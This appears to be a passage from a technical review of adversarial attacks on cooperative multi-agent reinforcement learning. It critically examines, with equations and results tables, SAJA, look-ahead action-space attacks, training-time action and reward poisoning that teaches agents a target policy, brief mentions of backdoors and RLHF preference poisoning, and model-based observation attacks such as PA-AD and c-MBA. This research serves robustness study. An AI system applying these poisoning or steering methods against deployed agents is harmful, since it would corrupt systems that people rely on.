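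The prediction fails if the critic is inaccurate. A critic may be inaccurate far from the actions that the team tried during training, which mostly lie close to the actors' own choices. Its slope can also be wrong where its values are nearly right. If the critic's error is 0.01 sin(100a), its value is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by 1. Slope errors matter more at a trained action, where the true gradient is close to zero, because they may then determine the signs of g.

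Even with a perfect critic, the attack is short-sighted because it ignores later attacks. For example, suppose a robot is walking beside a ledge. The attacker can slow the robot, which lowers the team's return by 1 point, or push it to the edge, which does not lower the return if no further attack follows. At the edge, one more push makes the robot fall and lowers the return by 10 points. A one-step attacker therefore slows the robot instead of pushing it to the edge.

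### Spreading a budget over motors and time

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared a short-sighted attack with one that plans ahead. Both target a single agent. The myopic attack has a separate budget b at every time step and solves

minimize r(sₜ, aₜ + δₜ) + r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + … subject to ‖δₜ‖ ≤ b,

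where the agent chooses all later actions without interference. An ℓ1 budget concentrates the perturbation on a few motors, while an ℓ2 budget spreads it more evenly. The look-ahead attack chooses the perturbations for a window of H steps together, under one total budget B, so it can save its budget for the steps where it matters most.

To do this, the attacker runs copies of the agent and environment to the end of the window and computes an unrestricted gradient perturbation at each step. It then projects the sizes of these perturbations onto the total budget B. For example, if the sizes are 3, 1 and 0.5 and B = 3, an ℓ1 projection subtracts 0.5 from each, leaving 2.5, 0.5 and 0, whereas a myopic attacker with the same total could use only 1 per step. The attacker rescales each perturbation to its new size, applies only the first, and plans again from the state the agent actually reaches,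 with the remaining budget and a shorter window.

The published procedure simulates forward using the agent's unperturbed actions. The attack therefore finds good moments to perturb its actions along the agent's normal course, but it does not plan a harmless-looking push that would lead the agent somewhere more vulnerable. It would exploit the ledge only if the robot came close to the edge anyway.

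Computing the gradient also requires an estimate of the reward. For agents trained with PPO, Lee and colleagues used the probability density that the policy assigns to an action, assuming that likely actions are good. If the policy is Gaussian, descending this density moves the action further from the mean, which makes it less typical but not always more harmful. For agents with a learned Q-function, they used that function instead.

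They tested the attacks on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with two continuous controls, using ten episodes per setting. With a total budget of B = 3 over a five-step window, the myopic attack was limited to 0.6 per step and did little damage, while the look-ahead attack clearly lowered the reward. At B = 5 both attacks worked, but the look-ahead attack did much more harm. Its advantage shrank at higher budgets, where the myopic attack was already severe. The look-ahead attack was also generally stronger on several simulated walking robots.

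In all but one of the Lunar Lander episodes that Lee and colleagues examined in detail, the attack perturbed the vertical control more than the horizontal one. A designer could use such a pattern to find which motors most need protection. In one of these episodes, the craft landed, took off again and hovered until the end, wasting fuel.

Lee and colleagues also cite a theorem that projected gradient descent with noisy gradients comes close to a local minimum. The theorem requires the gradient errors to be independent from step to step and zero on average, which they concede is hard to verify. A trained critic makes the same error every time it evaluates the same action, so the assumption is doubtful. Even if the assumption held, a local minimum may be far from the worst case.

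### SAJA: perturbing observations and actions together

SAJA, the attack by Guo and colleagues introduced earlier, targets whole teams. With δₛ as the perturbation of the observations and δₐ as the perturbation of the resulting commands, the joint problem is

minimize Q(s + δₛ, μ(s + δₛ) + δₐ) subject to ‖δₛ‖ ≤ εₛ and ‖δₐ‖ ≤ εₐ,

where μ stands for all the actors together. The problem is nonconvex and has many dimensions, so Guo and colleagues split it into two searches:

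1. With δₐ set to zero, find the δₛ that minimizes Q(s + δₛ, μ(s + δₛ)).
2. With the resulting observations s* fixed, find the δₐ that minimizes Q(s*, μ(s*) + δₐ).

Searching for the two perturbations separately makes each search simpler but can miss the best pair. The first search looks for the perturbation that does the most harm by itself, but a different one might lead to actions from which the second search could do more harm. At every time step, SAJA randomly selects a new set of victim agents and perturbs only those.

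Both searches evaluate the critic at the false state s + δₛ, but the environment responds to the true state s. The attacker can therefore lower the critic's estimate by making the situation look worse, without making the agents' actions worse. Minimizing Q(s, μ(s + δₛ) + δₐ) would avoid this problem.

#### A loss that also rewards distance

Guo and colleagues do not rely on the critic alone. In the first phase they maximize

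Lₛ = −αQ(s′, μ(s′)) + β‖μ(s′) − μ(s)‖₂,

where s′ is the current perturbed state. The second term grows as the agents' actions move away from the clean ones. The second phase uses the same kind of loss, with the final commands in place of μ(s′). The default weights are α = 0.01 and β = 0.99.

Guo and colleagues justify the distance term by proving that the loss of team value is at most a constant times √D, where D is the largest total Kullback–Leibler divergence that the attacker can cause between the agents' clean and perturbed action distributions. This implies that an attack has to change the actions to do much damage, but because the result is only an upper bound, a large change may still be harmless. In the beam example, moving both robots from 0 to 1 changes the joint action a great deal without any loss of value. The theorem is also of little use for MADDPG and FACMAC, because their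 actors are deterministic and the divergence between two different deterministic actions is infinite.

At the start of the first phase, the distance term is zero, and software libraries usually treat its gradient there as zero too. The critic term therefore determines the first step, however small its weight, because SAJA uses only the sign of the gradient. After that, the distance term mostly pushes the actions further in the direction they have already moved.

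When the attacker perturbs only the actions of three victims, with six action entries in total, the distance term contributes about 0.99/√6, or 0.40, to each entry of the gradient after the first step. With these weights, the critic would need a slope of more than 40 per unit of action to reverse the direction of an entry. In most cases, the 20-step search should therefore end at the same corner of the budget as a single sign step.

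#### The claimed bound

The bound that Guo and colleagues claim for one-step planning, mentioned earlier, has a simple form. If the critic's error never exceeds ε_Q, they argue, the team's value under SAJA is above its value under the best possible attack by at most

2ε_Q / (1 − γ).

With their discount factor of 0.85, that is about 13 times the critic's error. The ledge example contradicts this bound. With a perfect critic, ε_Q is zero, so the bound implies that the one-step attack is as good as any other, but it never makes the robot fall.

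The proof drops a term as higher-order, but that term is proportional to the damage SAJA does (the difference between the team's value without an attack and its value under SAJA), which need not be small. The proof also assumes that both searches find exact minima, and it treats the critic's value at the false state as the value at the true one. Bounded rewards always limit the gap, but that limit can be far larger than the one this formula gives.

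### Whether SAJA does more harm than random noise

Guo and colleagues tested SAJA on predator-prey teams of three and six predators, with budgets of 0.02 for each observation entry and 0.05 for each action entry. They compared the full attack with each of its phases alone and with random noise, which shifts every entry by the full budget in a random direction. The table gives the average team reward per episode with three victims.

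| Team | No attack | Random noise, observations | Random noise, both | Observation phase | Action phase | SAJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 predators, FACMAC | 194.66 | 180.58 | 177.22 | 189.20 | 179.34 | 175.38 |
| 3 predators, MADDPG | 134.59 | 129.09 | 128.08 | 131.78 | 129.74 | 127.26 |
| 6 predators, FACMAC | 311.55 | 306.83 | 304.42 | 306.98 | 301.19 | 296.57 |
| 6 predators, MADDPG | 33.67 | 33.02 | 33.98 | 33.78 | 34.44 | 33.50 |

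SAJA hurt the three-predator FACMAC team most, cutting its reward by 9.9 percent. It had almost no effect on the six-predator MADDPG team, which had learned little before the attack. Across all teams and numbers of victims, SAJA outperformed each of its two phases used alone in 10 of 12 settings.

Random noise came close to matching SAJA, however. On the three-predator FACMAC team, noise in both observations and actions lowered the average reward to 177.22, only 1.84 above the average under SAJA. Each average comes from 5 runs of 500 episodes, and rewards vary between episodes with a standard deviation of about 90. The standard error of each average, its typical chance variation, is therefore about 90/√2500, or 1.8, and the standard error of the difference between two independent averages is about 2.5. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 7, so the gap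 could be due to chance.

This calculation treats the reported spread as a standard deviation, as the results table labels it. Guo and colleagues elsewhere call it a variance, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.2. That is hard to reconcile with their results for random noise, where perturbing the actions of one, two and three victims gave rewards of 192.99, 194.90 and 190.99. With a standard error that small, the rise from one victim to two would be very unlikely.

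SAJA's total effect on this team is a drop of 19.28, which is more than seven standard errors and clearly real. Its lead over its own action phase is 3.96, or about 1.5 standard errors. In the 12 comparisons with random noise in both places, the difference exceeds two standard errors only for the six-predator FACMAC team with three victims, where SAJA leads by 7.85. But SAJA is ahead in 10 of the 12, which would happen only about 2 percent of the time if the two attacks were equally strong. Together, the results suggest that SAJA has a small advantage. Each team comes from a single training run, so the advantage may not carry over to another team trained the same way.

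The observation phase alone did less harm than random noise of the same size. The FACMAC team scored 189.20 under the observation phase and 180.58 under the noise, a difference of more than three standard errors. The observation phase also tended to move the actions less than the noise did, although 99 percent of the weight in its loss was on moving them, so the search evidently optimized that loss poorly. Evaluating the critic at the false state may have contributed, since it can send the early steps in a useless direction.

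Noise in the actions alone barely affected this team, probably because it had trained with larger disturbances than the attack's 0.05. During training, Guo and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every action for exploration.

#### Splitting the budget and the loss

In another test on the same team, Guo and colleagues divided a total budget εₛ + εₐ between observations and actions in 55 different ways. A budget of 0.03 for each did about as much damage as 0.08 on actions alone or 0.04 on observations alone. They argue that the joint attack is harder to detect than the observation-only attack because its largest change to any entry is 0.03 instead of 0.04. However, its total budget is larger (0.06 instead of 0.04), and a detector that monitors both observations and commands has two chances to catch it.

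They tested the loss function only on teams that had been trained to resist attacks. The combined loss gave the lowest reward in 12 of 15 settings, compared with versions that put almost all the weight on either the Q-value term or the distance term. It beat the Q-value version by more than two standard errors in four settings. It never beat the distance version by that much, and in two of its 12 wins the difference from the distance version was 0.05 or less. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the distance term, although the distance version still kept a weight of one millionth on the Q-value term, which is enough to decide the direction of the first step.

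### Changing actions during training

The attacks described so far leave the actors' parameters unchanged. Altering commands during training changes those parameters, because the agents attribute the effects of the altered actions to the actions they chose. An attacker can use this to teach the agents a policy of its choice.

The changes can be hard to notice because learning agents already act partly at random. *Model and Method* studies attacks that alter how agents in a cooperative team sample their actions during training. The alterations are kept small enough for teammates to mistake them for exploration. In the paper's experiments, the attacks significantly damaged the team's learning, even though the agents could adapt to the corrupted experience.

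*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) gives conditions under which an attacker can teach several agents a chosen target policy. The attacker sits between the agents and the environment and can replace actions, rewards or both. The paper measures how often an agent chooses something other than its target action, and how much the attacker intervenes, calculated as the number of replaced actions plus the total change in rewards. An attack is efficient and successful if both measures grow more slowly than the number of time steps, so that the agents almost always follow the target policy and the attacker almost never has to intervene.

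Replacing actions does not always work. To keep interference low, the attacker must leave the agents alone when they choose their target actions, so they receive the true rewards for these. If the target is already the worst option for some agent, no replacement can make the alternatives look worse. In a team with a shared reward, the attacker therefore cannot teach the agents to always take the worst joint action, which is the policy a hostile attacker would most like to teach.

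If every state has some joint action that is worse than the target for all agents, an attacker who knows the environment can succeed by changing actions only. When all m agents choose their target actions, it does nothing. When only j of them do, it replaces the joint action with the target one with probability

1/2 + j/(2m),

and otherwise with the worse one. For three agents, the probability is 1/2 if none complies, 2/3 if one does and 5/6 if two do. Each agent can therefore improve its own prospects by switching to its target action, whatever the others do. Liu and Lai prove that the target policy becomes the only equilibrium if the team can reach every state under it.

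An attacker who can also change rewards needs no knowledge of the environment. Whenever an agent deviates from the target action, the attacker substitutes that action and sets the agent's reward to zero. Deviating then leads to the same next state as complying but earns no reward. The attack cost is at most 2m·R(T)/R_min, where R_min is the smallest average reward under the target policy and R(T) bounds each agent's regret, the reward it loses by learning instead of playing the best fixed policy from the start. The attack assumes each agent receives its own reward. In a method such as FACMAC, which trains one critic on one team reward, the attacker could not punish agents individually.

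These theorems assume finite sets of states and actions. With continuous actions, the exact match in the definition of loss no longer makes sense. An agent that explores with Gaussian noise has zero probability of choosing exactly the target vector, so it would count as deviating at every step, even after learning the target policy almost perfectly. The attacker would have to intervene at every step, and the total amount of intervention would grow in proportion to the number of training steps.

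### A radius around the target action

Luo and colleagues solve this problem for a single agent with the lower confidence bound tree (LCBT), which leaves any action within a distance rₐ of the target unchanged. It replaces any other action with its current estimate of the worst one, which it finds with the tree search described earlier. The agent learns that actions inside the radius have their normal consequences and that all others lead to bad results.

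The radius determines how often the agent finds the acceptable region. In tests with one action entry between −1 and 1, Luo and colleagues used rₐ = 0.0625, which covers about 6 percent of the range. With five entries they raised rₐ to 0.497, but the ball fills only 0.5 percent of the action space. The attacker can wait for some episodes before intervening, because the true values of actions change smoothly and can guide the agent towards the region. Once the attack starts, it removes that smoothness at the edge of the radius.

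The tree's cautious estimate for a region is the average return observed for its representative action, minus separate allowances for the uncertainty caused by the limited number of trials, the size of the region, and the grouping of similar states. Each trial shrinks the allowance for limited trials. Once that allowance is no larger than the one for region size, more trials would add little, so the attacker splits the region in two.

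Luo and colleagues prove that the number of attacked steps is at most of order

R(T) + M·H³·Kᴱ·log(MT),

where K is the number of episodes, H the number of steps in each, T = KH, and M the number of groups into which the attacker divides the states. The result depends on several assumptions:

- Q changes by no more than a set amount between nearby actions or states.
- The best policy within the radius is better than the worst action in every state, by at least some fixed gap.
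- The groups of states are fine enough, relative to that gap, for one estimate to serve a whole group.
- The agent's regret R(T) grows more slowly than T even when compared with the best policy for each separate episode, since the attacker's choices keep changing what the agent experiences.

The last condition is the hardest to check because deep reinforcement learning methods generally lack such a guarantee. The bound also covers only the number of actions the attacker replaces. Unlike SAJA, LCBT does not limit how much the attacker can change each action.

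The exponent E is less than 1 but rises with the number of action entries. If the splits halve each of d entries in turn, as in Luo and colleagues' settings, the formula simplifies to E = d/(d + 2). Ignoring the logarithm, ten times as many episodes then multiply the search cost by about 2.2 with one entry and by about 6.3 with the eight entries of Ant.

Luo and colleagues tested LCBT on small movement tasks. In one, the agent learns to steer a vehicle towards the center of a square, while the target policy stays outside a circle around the center. They trained agents with PPO, DDPG (the single-agent method that MADDPG extends) and TD3, a later variant of DDPG with two critics. The table shows how often the trained agent's action fell within the radius after the longer of two training periods. For comparison, it includes an attacker who knows the worst action in advance.

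| Action entries | Learning method | Worst action known | LCBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DDPG | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 1 | PPO | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| 2 | DDPG | 77.5% | 70.7% |
| 2 | TD3 | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| 5 | DDPG | 88.1% | 64.6% |
| 5 | TD3 | 98.3% | 97.4% |

With five entries, LCBT still got the TD3 agent to learn the target policy almost completely, but it did much worse against DDPG. The attacker who knew the worst action also had less success with DDPG, so part of the difficulty comes from how that agent learns under attack and the rest from LCBT's search for that action.

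#### Extending the method to a team

Nobody appears to have published a multi-agent version of LCBT. The related-work review in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites only Liu and Lai and one other paper from 2023 for attacks on the rewards or actions of multi-agent learners. Single-agent research still faces the same obstacles. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) compares methods for planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a trained agent take a target action. It adapts two older methods to continuous actions by replacing their reward for an exact match with one based on distance from the target. It omits a third method, which has to find the action with the highest learned Q-value, because extending that step to continuous actions would need separate research.

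An attacker could combine the two approaches by setting a radius around each agent's target action and counting how many agents act within their radius. Liu and Lai's rule would then apply with "close to the target" in place of "equal to the target", although their proof would not automatically carry over. Early in training, all the agents would rarely act within their radii at the same time. If each of three predators with two action entries had a 7.5 percent chance of doing so, all three would succeed together in only about 0.04 percent of time steps.

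Dividing the states would be a greater obstacle. Luo and colleagues used 16 groups of states for their one-dimensional task and 59,049 for the five-dimensional one, or nine intervals per dimension. One predator's observation in the three-predator task has 16 entries, so nine intervals per entry would give about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ groups. A practical attack on a team would need a learned critic to generalize between states, and would then be subject to the critic errors that already limit SAJA.

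## Perturbing observations to steer a continuous action

An attacker who can falsify sensor readings but not motor commands must choose an action that would harm the team and find an observation that makes the victim's actor produce it.

### Choosing a target action from a list

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) treated these as two separate steps for a team with discrete actions. The team controls five StarCraft units and learned with QMIX, in which each agent estimates the value of each of its actions and a mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into a team value. The attacker can change one agent's observation, which has 96 features between −1 and 1.

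In the first step, the attacker trains a policy that picks the victim's actions to minimize the team's reward, while the other four agents keep their own policies. The attacker cannot rely on QMIX's estimates of team value. The mixing network learned from agents choosing their best actions, so its estimates are inaccurate when one agent chooses poor ones. To test the learned policy, Lin and colleagues gave it direct control of the victim and compared it with simpler rules.

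| Rule for the victim's actions | Average team reward | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random action | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest team value according to QMIX | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Lowest value according to the victim's own network | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Learned policy | 9.39 | 0% |

A victim that acts at random already makes the team lose almost every battle, so a careful choice of target adds fairly little in this task. Under the learned policy, the victim hides until its team is nearly beaten and then walks towards the enemy to be killed.

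In the second step, the attacker looks for an observation that makes the target action the victim's first choice. Changing one feature often raises or lowers the values of all the actions together, so Lin and colleagues change two at a time. They pick the pair that best separates the target from the other actions, and try larger steps if small ones fail. The complete attack cut the team's reward from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9 percent (the abstract's figure for the unattacked team) to zero, almost exactly the same result as controlling the victim directly. The average perturbation had an ℓ1 size of 8.3, equivalent to moving about four features across their full range.

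The attack was much less effective when the attacker could not steer the victim to the target action. With a small fixed step of 0.1, the team won 83 percent of its battles when the learned policy chose the targets, but only 2 percent when the target was the action to which the victim's network assigned the lowest value. The learned targets would have done more harm, but the attacker often failed to make the victim take those actions.

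Lin and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a penalty during the first step. The penalty grows with the difference between the values the victim's network assigns to its preferred action and to the target action. With the fixed small step, the penalty barely helped, since the team still won 81 percent of its battles. The value difference may be a poor measure of how hard an action is to produce, because the least valued action has the largest difference by definition and was still easier to produce. With the adaptive step, the penalty reduced the average perturbation from 9.0 to 8.3.

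### The same budget on a discrete and a continuous agent

A linear example shows what changes when the action is a real number. Suppose an agent has three observation entries and chooses between two discrete options by comparing their scores, called logits. The preferred option leads by 0.5, and the difference between the weights of the two logits is

w = (2, −1, 0.5), with ‖w‖₁ = 3.5.

An ℓ∞ budget of ε can shrink the lead of 0.5 by at most 3.5ε, so the agent changes its choice only if ε exceeds 0.5/3.5, or about 0.143. With ε = 0.1, the lead falls to 0.15 and the agent's choice stays the same.

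Now suppose a second agent uses the same weights to compute a motor command, a = w·o, with no threshold. With ε = 0.1, the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) raises the command by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35, and the opposite perturbation lowers it by the same amount. The size of this shift is proportional to ε, so halving ε halves it.

The example also shows why random noise can be a weak attack. If every entry moves by 0.1 in a random direction, the shifts partly cancel, and the typical change in the command (its root mean square) is ε‖w‖₂, or 0.23. When d entries have weights of equal magnitude, the worst perturbation moves the command √d times as far as typical noise does. This factor is 4 for an observation with 16 entries and about 10.5 for one with 111. Noise should therefore become a weaker substitute for a gradient attack as observations get longer.

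### Which actions an attacker can reach

The reachable set of a victim contains every action that its actor can output under the budget:

R(o) = { μ(o + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

For the single command above, this set is an interval extending 0.35 to either side of the clean command. The set can be much more restricted for an agent with two motors. Suppose the weights are (2, −1, 0.5) for the first motor and (2, −1, −0.5) for the second, both commands start at 0, and ε = 0.1. Either command can move by up to 0.35, but changing the first two observation entries shifts both commands equally, and only the third entry changes the difference between them. The commands can therefore differ by at most 0.1.

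If the attacker's target is (0.35, −0.35), the closest reachable action is (0.05, −0.05). Suppose the two motors carry the beam from the earlier example, where Q = −(a₁ − a₂)². The target would lower Q by 0.49, but the closest reachable action would lower it by only 0.01. An attacker who could change each command directly by up to 0.35 could reach the target.

A linear actor always has a convex reachable set, but a neural actor may not. For example, a network with two ReLUs can compute μ(o) = (o, |o|), which maps a single observation entry to two outputs. At o = 0 with ε = 0.5, the reachable set is a V whose arms end at (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). The midpoint of those ends, (0, 0.5), is not in the set. If an attacker wants that action, the closest reachable actions are (0.25, 0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), which are equally close to it, although one may be much more harmful than the other.

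Gradient descent from the clean observation finds neither of them. Software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so the computed gradient is zero and the search stays at (0, 0). When it starts from either end of the budget, the search moves to the closest point on that arm.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a policy changes continuously with its input, the set of policies an attacker can induce is connected and compact, meaning it is in one piece and includes its edges. This is because a continuous function maps a connected, compact region of observations to a connected, compact region of outputs. The paper does not claim that the set is convex. For an agent that always takes its top-ranked discrete action, the set is not connected, because it consists of separate options.

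This result implies that an agent with one motor has a convex reachable set, however complicated its network is, because a connected set of real numbers is an interval. In the version of HalfCheetah with six agents, each controlling one motor, the reachable joint actions form a box if every victim has its own budget. Finding the ends of each interval can still be hard, because the actor's output is a nonlinear function of the perturbation.

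### Learning which target to name

Lin and colleagues trained their target policy by letting it control the victim directly, so its training never included perturbations that missed the target. The attack by Sun and colleagues, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), trains the choice of target together with the search for a perturbation. It attacks a single agent and has two components. The first is the "director", a policy that proposes at every step how the victim's behavior should change. The attacker trains it by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the victim's reward as its reward. The second is a gradient search for an observation that changes the victim's behavior roughly as proposed. Sun and colleagues call this search the "actor", but it is not the network that computes the victim's actions.

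The original version is for discrete actions, where the victim's policy in each state is a list of probabilities. The director proposes a direction, such as more of action 1 and less of action 2, and the search pushes the probabilities as far in that direction as the budget allows. The search only needs to consider these largest changes because the victim's expected return never switches between rising and falling as the attacker moves the probabilities in one state along a straight line. Sun and colleagues prove that some optimal attack always lies on the outer edge of the set of policies the budget allows.

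Neither part of this applies directly to continuous actions. The attacker cannot list the probabilities of infinitely many actions, and the return may fall and then rise again as an action moves in one direction. For example, in the critic with a dip at (0.3, 0.3), moving both commands from 0 to 1 passes through the worst action and ends at a harmless one.

The continuous version therefore has the director name a target action â. For a deterministic victim, the search solves

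minimize ‖μ(o + δ) − â‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

If the victim is stochastic with a Gaussian policy, the attacker can use the mean of its distribution in place of μ. Sun and colleagues also offer a version that controls the spread. It minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the victim's distribution to a Gaussian centered on the target, with a standard deviation σ that the attacker chooses. If the victim's distribution has means mᵢ and independent spreads sᵢ, that divergence is

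Σᵢ [ ln(σ/sᵢ) + (sᵢ² + (mᵢ − âᵢ)²)/(2σ²) − ½ ].

In many PPO agents, the spread is set by separate parameters and does not depend on the observation. The attacker can then change only the means, so minimizing the divergence gives the same perturbation as minimizing the distance. Using the divergence helps only against victims whose spread depends on the observation.

The proof that PA-AD's formulation contains an optimal attack covers only finite sets of states and actions, but the central idea still works for a deterministic victim with continuous actions. The director can choose any target action, including the most harmful one in the reachable set, and an exact search would then find a perturbation that makes the victim take it. If the director chooses a target outside the set, it receives the reward for the action the victim takes instead and can learn to choose a better target.

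The published procedure is less exact because it searches with a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. Every entry with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget, even if the target is close. In the linear example, a target 0.1 above the clean command would shift the command by 0.35. The director can still learn which direction is harmful, but it cannot hit a target inside the reachable set unless the search takes smaller steps.

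#### Results on single robots

Sun and colleagues tested PA-AD on four simulated robots, each controlled by one PPO agent, with an ℓ∞ budget. The table compares average rewards over 50 episodes. MaxDiff changes the victim's action distribution as much as it can, whether or not the change is harmful. SA-RL trains a policy that outputs the observation perturbation directly, so it has no separate target action.

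| Robot | Observation entries | No attack | Random noise | MaxDiff | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD was the strongest attack on every robot except HalfCheetah. Its lead over SA-RL was largest on Ant, where the SA-RL policy outputs 111 numbers and PA-AD's director only eight. The large gap between MaxDiff and both learned attacks shows that the direction of a change matters as well as its size. This is relevant to SAJA because most of the weight in its loss rewards distance from the clean action, much as MaxDiff does.

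Random noise reduced Ant's reward by only 7 percent but Hopper's by 34 percent, although the noise budget for Ant was twice as large. This fits the expectation that noise has less effect when observations have more dimensions, but the robots also differ in how easily they fall.

PA-AD requires access to the victim's network and enough interaction with the environment to train the director. The experiments do not include teams. A director for a team would have to output a target for each victim, so its output would grow with the number of victims, and it would also have to learn which combinations of targets are harmful. Sun and colleagues also used the attack during training to make single agents more robust.

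### Steering a team towards a failure state

An attacker can avoid training a target policy by choosing a bad state to steer toward instead of a bad action. Weng and colleagues developed this idea for a single agent with continuous actions. They learned a model of how the environment responds to actions and used it to find perturbations that bring the agent closer to a chosen failure state. Pham and colleagues extended the idea to teams of agents. *Evaluating Robustness of Cooperative MARL* (2022) first described their attack, c-MBA (model-based attack on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning).

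#### Preparing the attack

The attacker first records transitions, each consisting of a state, the team's joint action and the next state. Some come from the trained team and others from random actions. The random ones matter because an attack makes the team act in ways that it normally wouldn't, and a model trained only on normal behavior could be wrong there. In the main experiments, the attacker has a million transitions for each robot. A network f with three hidden layers of 1,000 units learns to predict the next state by minimizing

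Σₜ ‖f(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖².

Next, the attacker chooses the failure state s_fail. Pham and colleagues set it by hand, using what they knew about each robot. For Walker2d, whose episode ends when the robot falls, the failure state has a height of 0. For HalfCheetah, the forward velocity is 0, and for Ant, the velocities in both horizontal directions are 0. The researchers acknowledge that they have no general procedure for choosing these values.

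The later version, *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, can also take the failure state from recorded data, so the attacker needs no expert knowledge. For example, the attacker could select the recorded state with the lowest reward. But that state might be very different from the team's current one, and a perturbation that brings the team only slightly closer to it may do no harm.

#### Solving for the perturbation

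At every time step, c-MBA solves

minimize ‖f(s, μ(o + δ)) − s_fail‖²

subject to three conditions. Each victim's perturbation δᵢ has a norm of at most ε, every other agent's perturbation is zero, and the perturbed readings stay within their possible range. Unlike SAJA's critic, the model receives the true state s, and only the actors receive the false observations.

The attacker starts from a random corner of the budget and repeats four operations 30 times:

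1. Compute the action of every agent, using perturbed observations for the victims and clean ones for the rest.
2. Use the model to predict the next state, ŝ.
3. Compute the gradient of the squared distance between ŝ and s_fail with respect to the perturbation.
4. Move the perturbation against that gradient and project it back into the allowed set.

The gradient in the third operation is

2 Jμᵀ J_fᵀ (ŝ − s_fail),

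where J_f contains the derivatives of the predicted state with respect to the actions and Jμ those of the actions with respect to the observations. The difference ŝ − s_fail indicates which way the state should move, J_fᵀ converts this into a direction for the actions, and Jμᵀ converts that into a direction for the observations. Because the attacker searches over observations from the start, there is never an unreachable target action to aim for. The failure state itself may be out of reach, but the attacker only needs to move towards it.

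Suppose a robot's velocity v changes according to

v′ = 0.9v + 0.5a,

and its actor outputs a = 0.2 when the reading is clean, which keeps the robot at v = 1. The failure state is v = 0. With the linear actor and ε = 0.1 from before, the attacker can lower the command by 0.35, to −0.15. The velocity then falls to 0.825 after one step and 0.668 after two. If the actor would otherwise keep outputting 0.2, the robot is almost stationary after eight steps. The attacker never looks further than one step ahead, but the effects accumulate because velocity carries over from each step to the next.

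#### Results on Multi-Agent MuJoCo

Pham and colleagues trained their teams with MADDPG and compared c-MBA with two kinds of random noise and a continuous version of the attack by Lin and colleagues. In that version, they trained an adversarial policy for a million steps to choose the victim's target action, then searched for a perturbation with repeated sign-gradient steps. They do not mention the penalty for targets that are hard to reach when describing this baseline.

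The table shows how much more reward the team lost under c-MBA than under each of the other attacks. An entry of 42 percent means that c-MBA reduced the reward by 1.42 times as much as the other attack did.

| Setting | Compared with the Lin-style attack | Compared with Gaussian noise | Compared with uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, one victim, ℓ∞ budget 0.05 | 42% | 340% | 573% |
| Ant, two victims, ℓ∞ budget 0.025 | 68% | 522% | 713% |
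| HalfCheetah with six agents, one victim, ℓ1 budget 1.0 | 156% | 37% | 42% |

The percentages against noise on Ant are large partly because noise did little damage at these small budgets, and the difference was smaller at a budget of 0.1. In an example with one victim, the Ant team's reward fell from 2,646 without an attack to 1,664 under uniform noise, 903 under the Lin-style attack and 367 under c-MBA. The loss under c-MBA was 2.3 times the loss under uniform noise. Ant flipped over under c-MBA, ending the episode early, although the failure state specified only zero horizontal velocity. The paper gives three different lengths for this episode (409, 440 and 738 steps), so the example is better evidence of how the robot fails than of how quickly it fails.

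With two victims, c-MBA did better than the other attacks in five of the six settings and brought the team's reward close to zero or below it at low budgets. In the HalfCheetah test, the Lin-style attack did only about half as much damage as Gaussian noise. This could be because the attack's targets were unreachable, and repeatedly trying to approach such a target may leave the victim with an action that isn't very harmful.

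On Walker2d, the Lin-style attack was stronger than c-MBA at budgets up to 0.2, which contradicts the abstract's claim that c-MBA consistently outperforms the other attacks in all tested environments. The choice of failure state may explain this result. A torque changes the robot's acceleration immediately, but the robot's height changes noticeably only after several steps, so predicting height one step ahead gives little information about which torque will make the robot fall.

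Each reported reward is an average over 16 episodes. In this comparison, c-MBA also has information that the other attacks lack, because an expert has already specified what failure looks like. The Lin-style attack has to learn this from the team's rewards.

#### How accurate the model has to be

To test whether c-MBA needs an accurate model, Pham and colleagues attacked one agent in Ant using three versions of f. They measured each version's mean squared error on 100,000 held-out transitions. Before any training, the error was 1.241.

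| Training transitions | Passes through the data | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.69 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 0.79 |

The three attacks did similar damage, even though the crudest model's error had fallen by only about a third from its initial value. An attack does not need an accurate prediction of the whole next state if its model gets the direction of the relevant effects right. In the velocity example, a model with v′ = 0.5v + 0.1a would predict the next velocity badly but still lead to the same perturbation on the first step, because it correctly predicts that lowering the command lowers the velocity.

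Pham and colleagues test only one robot and one victim, and do not report an attack with the untrained network. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the damage depends on what the model has learned.

#### Limits of the method

A one-step horizon is enough when progress towards failure accumulates, as it does with velocity. It misses attacks in which the team must first move away from the failure state to become vulnerable, or in which an action does its harm several steps later. A longer prediction could find such attacks, but its errors would grow with each step.

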